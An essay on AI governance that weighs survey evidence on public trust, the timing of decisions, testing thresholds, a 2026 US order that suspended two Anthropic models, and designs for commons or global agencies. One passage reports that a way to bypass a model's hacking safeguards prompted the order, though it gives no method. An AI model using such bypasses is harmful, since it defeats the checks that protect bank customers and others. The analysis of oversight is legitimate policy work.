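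In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) showed people pairs of invented proposals for governing AI and asked them to pick one from each pair. The survey company Dynata recruited at least 2,000 adults in each of seven countries (Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States) in December 2025, with quotas for age, gender and education. Each proposal favoured either safety or innovation, gave authority to either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Because these features appeared in many combinations, Lundgren and Tallberg could work out how much each one affected people's choices. If a feature made no difference, people would choose proposals with it half the time.

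Proposals that favoured safety won about 56 per cent of the time, and those that favoured innovation about 44 per cent. Respondents also preferred governments to firms and international to national rules, but only about a quarter as strongly, with a gap of roughly 3 points in each case. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international ones. So people in the two countries with the leading developers will accept international law if asked about it alone, but they don't choose it over their own country's rules. A treaty would need those two governments more than any others, and their citizens seem unlikely to push for one.

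Respondents favoured international rules more strongly for AI in warfare than for AI in workplaces or policing, perhaps because weapons harm people in other countries. A model that lets criminals break into foreign banks would also harm people abroad, so a question about releasing such a model might produce more support for international control, but neither survey asked one. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle asked 2,000 US adults about the most powerful AI systems and found very strong support for monitoring and oversight.

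### Trust in governments

Online panels leave out people who are offline, but Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* interviewed people by phone in 13 countries and face to face in ten more, including India, Kenya and Nigeria. In early 2025, Pew surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States, and it put the same questions to 3,605 Americans. It asked how much people trusted their own country, the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. People could answer "a lot of", "some", "not too much" or "no trust", according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025).

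In the median country, 55 per cent of people had at least some trust in their own country, 53 per cent in the EU, 37 per cent in the United States and 27 per cent in China. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* found almost the same level of trust in people's own governments, averaging 54 per cent across 30 countries, and found that people trusted governments more than businesses.

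Pew's median is the middle figure when the countries are put in order, so it gives every country equal weight, whatever its population. Greece, where 22 per cent trusted their country to regulate AI, counts as much as India, where 89 per cent did. The median therefore does not measure the share of the world's people who trust their governments to regulate AI.

Trust in a government's ability to regulate AI also seems to depend a lot on who is in office. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found that in most of the countries surveyed, supporters of the governing party were more trusting. In the United States, 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats trusted their country to regulate AI well. In India, 71 per cent had a lot of trust, although only 14 per cent had heard a lot about AI. Many respondents were probably judging their government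 in general, and some could change their answer after an election.

The wording of the question also affects how many people say they trust government. Pew found that 44 per cent of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI "effectively". Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, as dev.ua reports, puts the share who trust their government to regulate it responsibly at 31 per cent. In late 2025, YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic (2026), and 20 per cent trusted the federal government to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. International bodies also got 20 per cent, state and local governments 19 per cent, AI companies 15 per cent and independent experts 43 per cent. The low figure for companies is easier to believe because Anthropic, an AI company itself, paid for the survey and published the result.

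### Richer and poorer countries

Gillespie and colleagues compared the countries that the International Monetary Fund classes as advanced economies with those it classes as emerging:

| | Advanced | Emerging |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in big technology companies | 64% | 84% |
| Confidence in the national government | 58% | 65% |
| Think current AI safeguards are adequate | 37% | 55% |
| Think there is already too much AI regulation | 20% | 38% |

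"Confidence" here means at least moderate confidence that an institution will develop and use AI in the public's best interests. People can have that confidence in an institution without wanting it to make the rules. Universities and research institutions inspired the most confidence in both advanced economies (85 per cent) and emerging ones (88 per cent).

People in emerging economies had more confidence in every type of institution, but the difference was largest for technology companies. Lundgren and Tallberg found something similar when they made people choose between government regulation and self-regulation by technology firms. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, while Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people turn to private alternatives where the state is poorly equipped to govern a complex technology. If so, Brazilians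 may support self-regulation because they doubt their state's ability to regulate, and they might prefer a public regulator if they thought they could get a competent one.

The comparison calls for caution. The emerging group includes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which are rich, and none of the world's poorest countries. Half of all respondents had a university education. Confidence in the government was especially high in China, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, where criticising the authorities may get a person into trouble, so some respondents may have answered cautiously rather than sincerely. Gillespie and colleagues, Pew, and Lundgren and Tallberg did not survey anyone in Peru, so their figures do not cover the woman in Lima.

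Most people also answered without knowing much about existing rules. Gillespie and colleagues found that 83 per cent did not know of any law or policy on AI in their country, yet 43 per cent thought current safeguards were adequate. A deliberative poll, which briefs people before asking for their views, might well get different answers.

### Experts or elected members?

The Collective Intelligence Project, the nonprofit that worked with Anthropic on its public constitution, runs regular surveys called Global Dialogues. It recruits participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants answer questions in their own words and vote on one another's answers. In February 2026 it ran a round with the Windfall Trust, which works on sharing the wealth from AI. The project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports 1,041 participants in 64 countries. Simpson, who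 compared the results with four governments' AI strategies, reports 1,023 in 62.

The participants considered an imaginary global fund that would distribute wealth from AI. When the fund was just starting, 52 per cent wanted a small team of experts to run it. Once it reached global scale, 69 per cent wanted a large representative council. But only 34 per cent thought the council's members should be chosen mainly by election, while 48 per cent preferred selection by expertise and 11 per cent preferred appointment by governments.

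A council could probably be both representative and chosen for expertise only if somebody decided what counts as expertise and which groups need representing. Participants may have wanted qualified people from every region, which a nominating committee like ICANN's could provide. But they were thinking about a fund that gives money away, and people might want more direct control over a body that could approve a dangerous model.

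Some answers were hard to reconcile. When asked what their community should get if AI automated many jobs, 57 per cent of respondents chose free public services and 10 per cent chose cash. But when asked how a global fund should deliver its help, 67 per cent chose cash sent straight to people and 9 per cent chose government grants or better public services. A campaigner could cite either result as what the public wants. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust governments to provide them, and 56 per cent did say they distrusted their government.

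Simpson puts too much weight on this round's sample by treating it as evidence about the general population and concluding that the four governments' strategies neglect what people say they need. Two thirds of the participants were under 35, and 98 per cent encountered AI at least once a week, while more than a quarter of humanity is offline. The Collective Intelligence Project itself warns that the survey is not a representative opinion poll.

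### Eighty thousand users

Anthropic's largest study reached far more people. For one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with an account for its chatbot, Claude, to an interview with Claude. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Claude asked what they would want from AI if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had brought them any closer to it, and how AI could develop in ways that went against their values. Claude then sorted the answers into categories.

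Anthropic did not ask respondents who should govern AI, but 14.7 per cent of them raised a concern about governance, such as unclear liability or too little democratic oversight. The share was 19 per cent in Oceania, 18 per cent in North America and 12 per cent in East Asia. These figures count only people who thought to mention governance, so they don't measure how many want regulation. When YouGov asked Americans directly, 71 per cent said the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI.

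The sample is very large but uneven. About 23,000 of the interviews came from North America and about 2,000 from sub-Saharan Africa, which has roughly three times as many people, so someone in North America was about 40 times as likely to be interviewed as someone in sub-Saharan Africa. Anthropic could correct for this by giving African answers more weight, but Africans who use Claude probably differ from those who don't.

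A larger sample would not reduce this kind of error, which is why Landemore's plan to consult chatbot users could misjudge what the public wants. Suppose that a share *p* of all people hold some view, and that the share among users differs from it by *b*. A survey of very many users will be wrong by about *b*. A random sample of *n* people from the whole population has a typical error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The two are equally accurate when

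*n* = *p*(1 − *p*)/*b*².

In Anthropic's survey of Americans, 64 per cent of all respondents worried that AI would take jobs, compared with 54 per cent of those who used AI at work every day. On this question, a survey of millions of daily users would be about as accurate as a random sample of 23 Americans, because a sample that small has a standard error of about 10 percentage points (0.64 × 0.36 / 0.10² ≈ 23), the same as the gap between the two groups.

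Users are a better guide to public opinion on some other questions. Among Americans who used AI every day both at work and at home, 74 per cent wanted the government involved, 3 points more than among the public. By the same formula, a random sample of about 230 people would typically be off by as much. But Anthropic knows the gap is small only because it also surveyed people who don't use AI.

### Control, payment or a say

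People who object to how developers use their data may want to keep it out of a model, be paid for it, or influence what the developer does next. People didn't have to choose between the three in any of these surveys, but their answers offer some clues about which they prefer.

In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 86 per cent said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if people could opt out of having their data used. Between 82 and 84 per cent said the same about six of the other seven safeguards listed, so this is weak evidence that people care more about opting out than about, say, human oversight.

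Interviews give a better idea of what control would involve. Almost all the creative workers interviewed for *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) wanted companies to ask before training a model on their work. They also wanted to know how long a company would keep their work, for instance after they had left. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) describes "reluctant data contributors", who would withdraw their data if they could. One of them, a volunteer moderator of an online community, had to either leave it or accept that her work would train AI, and she did not want anyone to take her staying as consent. These people have an unusually direct interest in the matter, so their answers don't show how common such wishes are.

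When the Global Dialogues asked why people should share in AI's benefits, 46 per cent answered that AI is built on shared human knowledge, and 32 per cent that it will take people's jobs. Only 13 per cent chose the reason that developers had trained AI on people's data without consent. This suggests limited support for paying people for their data, although some who chose other reasons might still accept payment. The most popular reason supports a share for everyone, including people who have never put anything online, rather than payment according to each person's contribution.

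Among the Claude users, 13 per cent raised surveillance and privacy, and 4 per cent raised intellectual property and data rights. Governance came up more often than either. So for many people, stronger data rights would probably not replace a say over AI itself. People can also want both, since Americans chose privacy as an area for strong government action more often than any other.

### What a majority can settle

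Surveys can help predict which arrangements people would tolerate. If only 15 per cent of Americans trust AI companies to make the decisions, a system that leaves everything to the companies will struggle to keep public support. A panel of independent experts would start with much more goodwill, though it could lose this after an unpopular decision.

The people who run a survey choose whom to ask and which answers to offer. Pew asked respondents whether they trusted the EU but did not ask about the UN. Gillespie and colleagues' respondents could support international law without saying which countries should write it. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* invites AI companies and governments, among others, to submit questions. None of this is improper, but a different list of options could produce a different favourite.

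A majority's preference also doesn't show who is entitled to decide. Suppose most Americans wanted only their own government to control the stronger model, and most people elsewhere wanted an international body to control it. The majority view would then depend on whether everyone was counted or only Americans. Deciding whom to count is the boundary problem again, and another survey could not solve it.

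People may also prefer an arrangement that would give power to somebody they distrust. In the February round, 38 per cent of participants agreed that AI would manage its own effects on people's lives better than elected governments would, and 28 per cent disagreed. Agnew, the Collective Intelligence Project's research director, reports that about 57 per cent of participants in the Global Dialogues trusted AI chatbots, but only 35 per cent trusted the companies that make them. Handing these decisions to a chatbot would give power to the company that trains it.

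## Which decisions could each group take in time, and who would enforce them?

Surveys usually ask who should make decisions about AI in general. But the release of the stronger model involves at least six decisions, which call for different knowledge and leave very different amounts of time:

| Decision | Who knows most | Time available | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What data may the developer use? | Contributors and the people the data describe | Months, before training | Courts and data regulators |
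| How much risk is acceptable? | The people who would bear it, once they have heard the evidence | Months, if they start early | The host state |
| Does the model pass its tests? | Security testers | Weeks | The host state or the developer |
| Should someone stop it in an emergency? | The developer, banks and security agencies | Hours | The developer or the host state |
| How should people share the gains? | Economists, and people who know their own needs | Years | Tax authorities |
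| Who can appeal, and to whom? | Injured people and the developer | Days for a stop, years for damages | Courts |

### From the training data to the appeal

People with claims to the data can influence what a model is trained on, but only before training, when nobody knows what it will be able to do.

A citizens' assembly could decide how much risk to accept, if testers can apply its answer. Suppose members decide that the model must succeed in fewer than 1 per cent of its attempts to break into a well-defended test bank. If the model's true success rate is *r*, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, testers need to see 299 failures in a row. If members choose 0.1 per cent instead, testers need nearly 3,000. At 30 attempts a day, the first standard takes 10 days to check and the second takes 100, so members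 should hear from the testers before they choose.

Independent testers should then decide whether the model meets the threshold, since the developer profits if it passes. But testers can only try the attacks they think of, and a criminal may find a better one.

In an emergency there is no time to consult anyone, so somebody needs the authority to act immediately and justify it later. If criminals start using an AI model to empty bank accounts in Lima on a Saturday night, the banks will notice first, and the developer can cut off access within minutes. To limit abuse of this authority, the cutoff could expire after two weeks unless a broader group confirmed it.

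Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a stop like this is impossible once a developer has published the model's weights. Thorlin (2026) writes in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that Supreme Court rulings have left the US government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. An assembly could reasonably set a stricter threshold for publishing weights, because nobody could correct a mistake afterwards.

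Decisions about sharing the gains can take longer. Governments can tax a developer's profits years after a release, but only if they have the power to tax that developer. A country without that power, such as Peru, would do better to negotiate its share before the release, while the developer or its host state still wants something from other countries.

Appeals have to serve both developers and people who say a model harmed them. A developer whose model has been stopped loses money every day and needs a quick ruling. The woman in Lima wants her savings back, and may need years to prove that the developer's carelessness, rather than her bank's, caused the loss. An American court could also decide that her case should be heard in Peru instead. Her bank or government could more easily bring one claim for thousands of customers.

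Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants developers to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with every AI law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but thinks liability can't ensure safety on its own, because it doesn't give developers the right incentives. A developer can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

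### Seven times in ten months

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks their progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that a model completes half the time. The tasks are mostly in software. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, so over *t* months it grows by a factor of 2 to the power *t*/3.6.

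The UN's first Dialogue on AI took place in July 2026, and the second will start about 300 days later. If the horizon keeps growing at its current rate, it will grow nearly sevenfold between the two meetings. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes a US law that would slow AI developers down. It would require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a general effort to pace progress, and a "speed limit" on the use of AI to build better AI. Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days and has delayed an early stage of training its next model by at least six weeks,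 according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*.

| Process | Length | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own wait | 14 days | 1.1 times |
| Global Citizens' Assembly on food | 56 days | 1.4 times |
| Wait that Amodei proposes for the law | 60 to 90 days | 1.5 to 1.8 times |
| From the UN's first Dialogue to its second | About 300 days | 6.7 times |

Being able to do tasks seven times as long doesn't make a model seven times as capable or as dangerous. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time always changed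 by less than 10 per cent. If the 3.6-month estimate were wrong by 10 per cent in either direction, the length of tasks that models can do would grow by a factor of between 5.6 and 8.3 from one UN meeting to the next. The trend could also change before May, but even if it were much slower, the delegates would be discussing models that did not exist when they last met.

The reason for the speed limit is that AI already helps to build AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times, and METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. A wait would interrupt this process but not end it. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because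 he fears authoritarian states would get ahead.

His wait applies to using the model for AI research, so by itself it would not delay a public release. If the law covered releases too, 60 to 90 days would give testers enough time to complete the 299 attempts. An assembly as long as the one on food would have just enough time to finish if organisers had already chosen the members and hired the translators. Anthropic's 14 days would be long enough for the tests but not the assembly.

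Slow bodies can still be useful if they set the rules before a model exists. For example, they could set a threshold for a model's ability to break into banks' computer systems without knowing which developer would train the model or how. But they can't set thresholds for dangers nobody has thought of, so someone would also need the power to delay a model that passed every test and still seemed alarming.

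### How the US government stopped two models

A threshold or a waiting period needs someone who can make developers respect it. In June 2026, the US government showed how quickly a host state can do this. On June 12, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5, released that week, and Mythos 5, the more powerful model on which Fable 5 was based. According to *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. By that evening, Anthropic had switched both models off for everyone. Tech Policy Press explains that the company had no reliable way to screen users by nationality.

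The government was apparently worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that stopped Fable 5 from doing some hacking tasks, such as finding flaws in software. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, reports that Anthropic called the problem narrow and had received no detailed written support for the government's position. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that the company accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but objects that this order did not follow a transparent process set out in law. The models were available again 19 days later, on July 1.

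The order's legality is doubtful. Export controls normally restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology, and Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply them to the mere use of a model. A chatbot's users receive its answers, not the model itself. A Harvard Law Review essay argues that the government could have tried to control particular answers, but that its letter clearly targeted the models. Just Security noted soon afterwards that the government had published neither the order nor its legal basis, which was probably a 2018 law on export controls. That law exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of agency actions, which makes it harder for a developer to appeal.

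Ten days before it stopped the two models, the government had set up a voluntary system to examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticised that system for relying on broad presidential discretion and avoiding the ordinary rulemaking process. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said the system had become a licensing system in practice, although the government still hadn't published the framework. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, or whether developers could share those models with other governments.

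The June order would not have protected the woman in Lima if it had worked as written. If Anthropic had been able to screen its users, American criminals could have kept using the models to attack her bank, while the bank's Peruvian security staff lost access. She was safer only because the company had to shut everyone out. The US government also had no duty to consult Peru before it gave the order or before it allowed access again.

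Host states can stop a model in hours, but they do it for their own reasons. Amodei's proposed law would at least make the process public. He would also let American states impose stricter rules than the federal government, which would give voters in California, but not people in Peru, another way to influence developers.

### What a body without legal power could do

METR has no legal power over anyone, but Anthropic gave it extensive inside access in 2026 to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains the terms. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose which important evidence was missing. Readers therefore got an independent opinion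 and a warning that they couldn't check much of the evidence behind it.

A world body with similar access could test the stronger model and publish whether it met the assembly's threshold. Banks, insurers and governments could then refuse to deal with a developer that released a model after it had failed the test. The host state would also find it harder to claim it hadn't known about the danger.

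Publicity has less effect on a developer that doesn't sell abroad, such as a secret military project. The body would also need the developer's permission to enter, and possibly the host state's. Amodei wants the law to require evaluators inside each company with roughly the access that employees have, and Anthropic has begun working with some voluntarily. If developers choose the evaluators and can dismiss them, the evaluators have a reason to soften their findings. A world body could instead nominate some of the evaluators and insist that they may always publish whether a model passed, even if the developer removes the details.

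### Seven groups with a veto

Other designs would give outsiders formal power. *The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) proposes giving the public more power as the risk increases. For low-risk uses of AI, developers and regulators would hold hearings and invite comments. Medium-risk uses would go to citizens' panels and workshops. For high-risk uses, groups of stakeholders would make binding decisions, with vetoes and a right of appeal. The plan recognises the expertise of seven groups: technical practitioners, academic researchers, elected representatives, civil society, industry, affected communities and international partners.

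The stronger model would surely count as high-risk. If each of the seven groups had a veto and independently approved nine releases in ten, all seven would approve only 0.9⁷, or 48 per cent, of releases. If approval from five groups were enough, 97 per cent would go ahead. In practice the groups would often agree because they would see the same test results, so deadlock would be less common than this. But seven vetoes would still block many releases that most of the groups wanted.

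It makes sense to require broad agreement to release a model but to let very few people order a temporary stop. If the groups can't agree on a release, the model stays in the laboratory and people wait longer for benefits such as cheaper medicines. But if every group can veto a stop, any one of them can keep a model running while it is emptying bank accounts.

Vetoes also affect who would be worth bribing. If each of the seven groups had a veto, a developer would have to win over all of them to get a release approved, but a rival could block it by winning over just one. The industry group might already include that rival. Under a five-of-seven rule, the developer would need five groups and the rival three, so the process would be harder for the rival to abuse but easier for the developer to abuse.

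The scheme depends on who decides which risks are high. A developer that persuaded the regulator to call its model medium-risk would face a panel instead of seven vetoes. Sahoo and Chhawacharia propose rating risks with a severity score that combines the judgements of different stakeholders. But someone has to choose how much weight each stakeholder gets. Sahoo and Chhawacharia concede that their method may overlook strategic manipulation and that it is unclear how to choose legitimate representatives of affected communities.

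Time is another problem, because the plan begins with two years of small trials, such as cities overseeing political chatbots, and only then makes its risk assessments mandatory for some systems. If the time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about a hundredfold during those two years. Sahoo and Chhawacharia have sensible reasons for going slowly, since regulators need experience and companies will resist. They don't explain how the groups would make a powerful developer obey a veto.

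### Managing AI like a fishery

Elinor Ostrom won the Nobel memorial prize in economics for showing that people can often manage a shared resource without selling it off or handing it to the state. She studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, some run by their users for centuries, and identified eight features that the lasting ones tended to share. Garrido-Merchán uses these features to classify ways of managing AI as a commons. He applies each feature to five layers of AI: data, computing power, models, knowledge (including tests), and energy.

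The eight features can be read as a list of jobs. A community has to define who belongs to it, match what members take to what they contribute, let those affected change the rules, monitor compliance, punish violations in proportion, settle disputes cheaply, get the state to recognise its right to organise, and divide large problems between local and wider bodies. Different groups could do these jobs, with an assembly choosing the safety threshold, testers monitoring compliance, and the host state punishing violations. A developer that filed a report late might get a warning, one that obstructed the testers might be fined, and one that released the model without passing the tests might lose its computing power.

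Under Ostrom's rule, monitors of a shared resource should answer to its users or be users themselves. METR's monitoring of Anthropic falls short of this because Anthropic decided what evidence the public could see.

The classification helps identify which powers are missing, but not who should have them. The main obstacles Garrido-Merchán lists include the lack of computing power, free-riding and "openwashing", in which a company advertises a model as open while keeping control of it.

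Fisheries also differ from AI models in who gets hurt. Fishers who take too many fish mostly harm one another, so each has a reason to support limits. But the members of an AI commons could all gain from a model that breaks into other people's banks, so they might vote to release it. Good internal rules would help the woman in Lima only if the commons counted her as a member or a law protected her from the commons.

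### One agency for the world

A single global agency could include people like her. In *Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence*, Bullock (2025) imagines that the world has built one AGI, with a Global AGI Agency as its main controller. The UN, the IEEE (an international association of engineers), and a coalition of governments and companies would jointly support the agency. Ordinary people would get access to the AGI and some way to hold the agency to account.

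Bullock sees large potential benefits but lists ten challenges, including private-sector resistance, unequal representation and the concentration of power. If the agency both controlled the AGI and judged whether it was safe, it would have much the same conflict of interest as a developer that evaluates its own system. Member companies that supplied the computing power could also threaten to leave, and any large member government could stall a decision by refusing to carry it out. Having separate bodies test and operate the system would reduce the conflict of interest but give members more places to disagree.

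Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) warns that if the first AGI quickly led to systems far more capable than people, the project that built it could become a world government in practice. Forethought therefore tentatively prefers a coalition of democratic governments to a company, a single state or a global democracy. Each member would have a fixed, weighted share of the votes, so that none could gain power by rapidly creating new citizens, including digital ones. The arrangement would be temporary, and countries left out would receive major benefits and credible promises that the coalition would respect their sovereignty.

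Forethought argues that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while including the rest of humanity adds much less in proportion. That is a good reason to fear a dictator more than an incomplete coalition, but the billions of people left out would each still lose their entire say. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with only 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the coalition. However, people may want a strong leader at home without wanting one to control the world's AI, and a founding member could itself become authoritarian and keep its fixed votes.

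*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, calls for a system centred on the UN, with clear responsibilities for governments, companies and other stakeholders. Unlike Forethought's coalition, which would leave China out, a UN system would include China and every other autocracy. The paper's contributors came from universities in several countries and from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax, which develop AI models. These companies' knowledge is useful, but they have an obvious interest in which rules they would have to follow.

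Governments would have to set up either design by agreeing on the first members and their votes, and the United States could refuse to enforce anything it disliked against American developers. It might accept a narrow power more easily than a world agency. For example, a treaty could let an outside body order any developer to suspend a model for two weeks if the body published its evidence, and the host state would then have to enforce the order. The United States would have to consent to the treaty, but Peru would not have to persuade it again while the banks were losing money.
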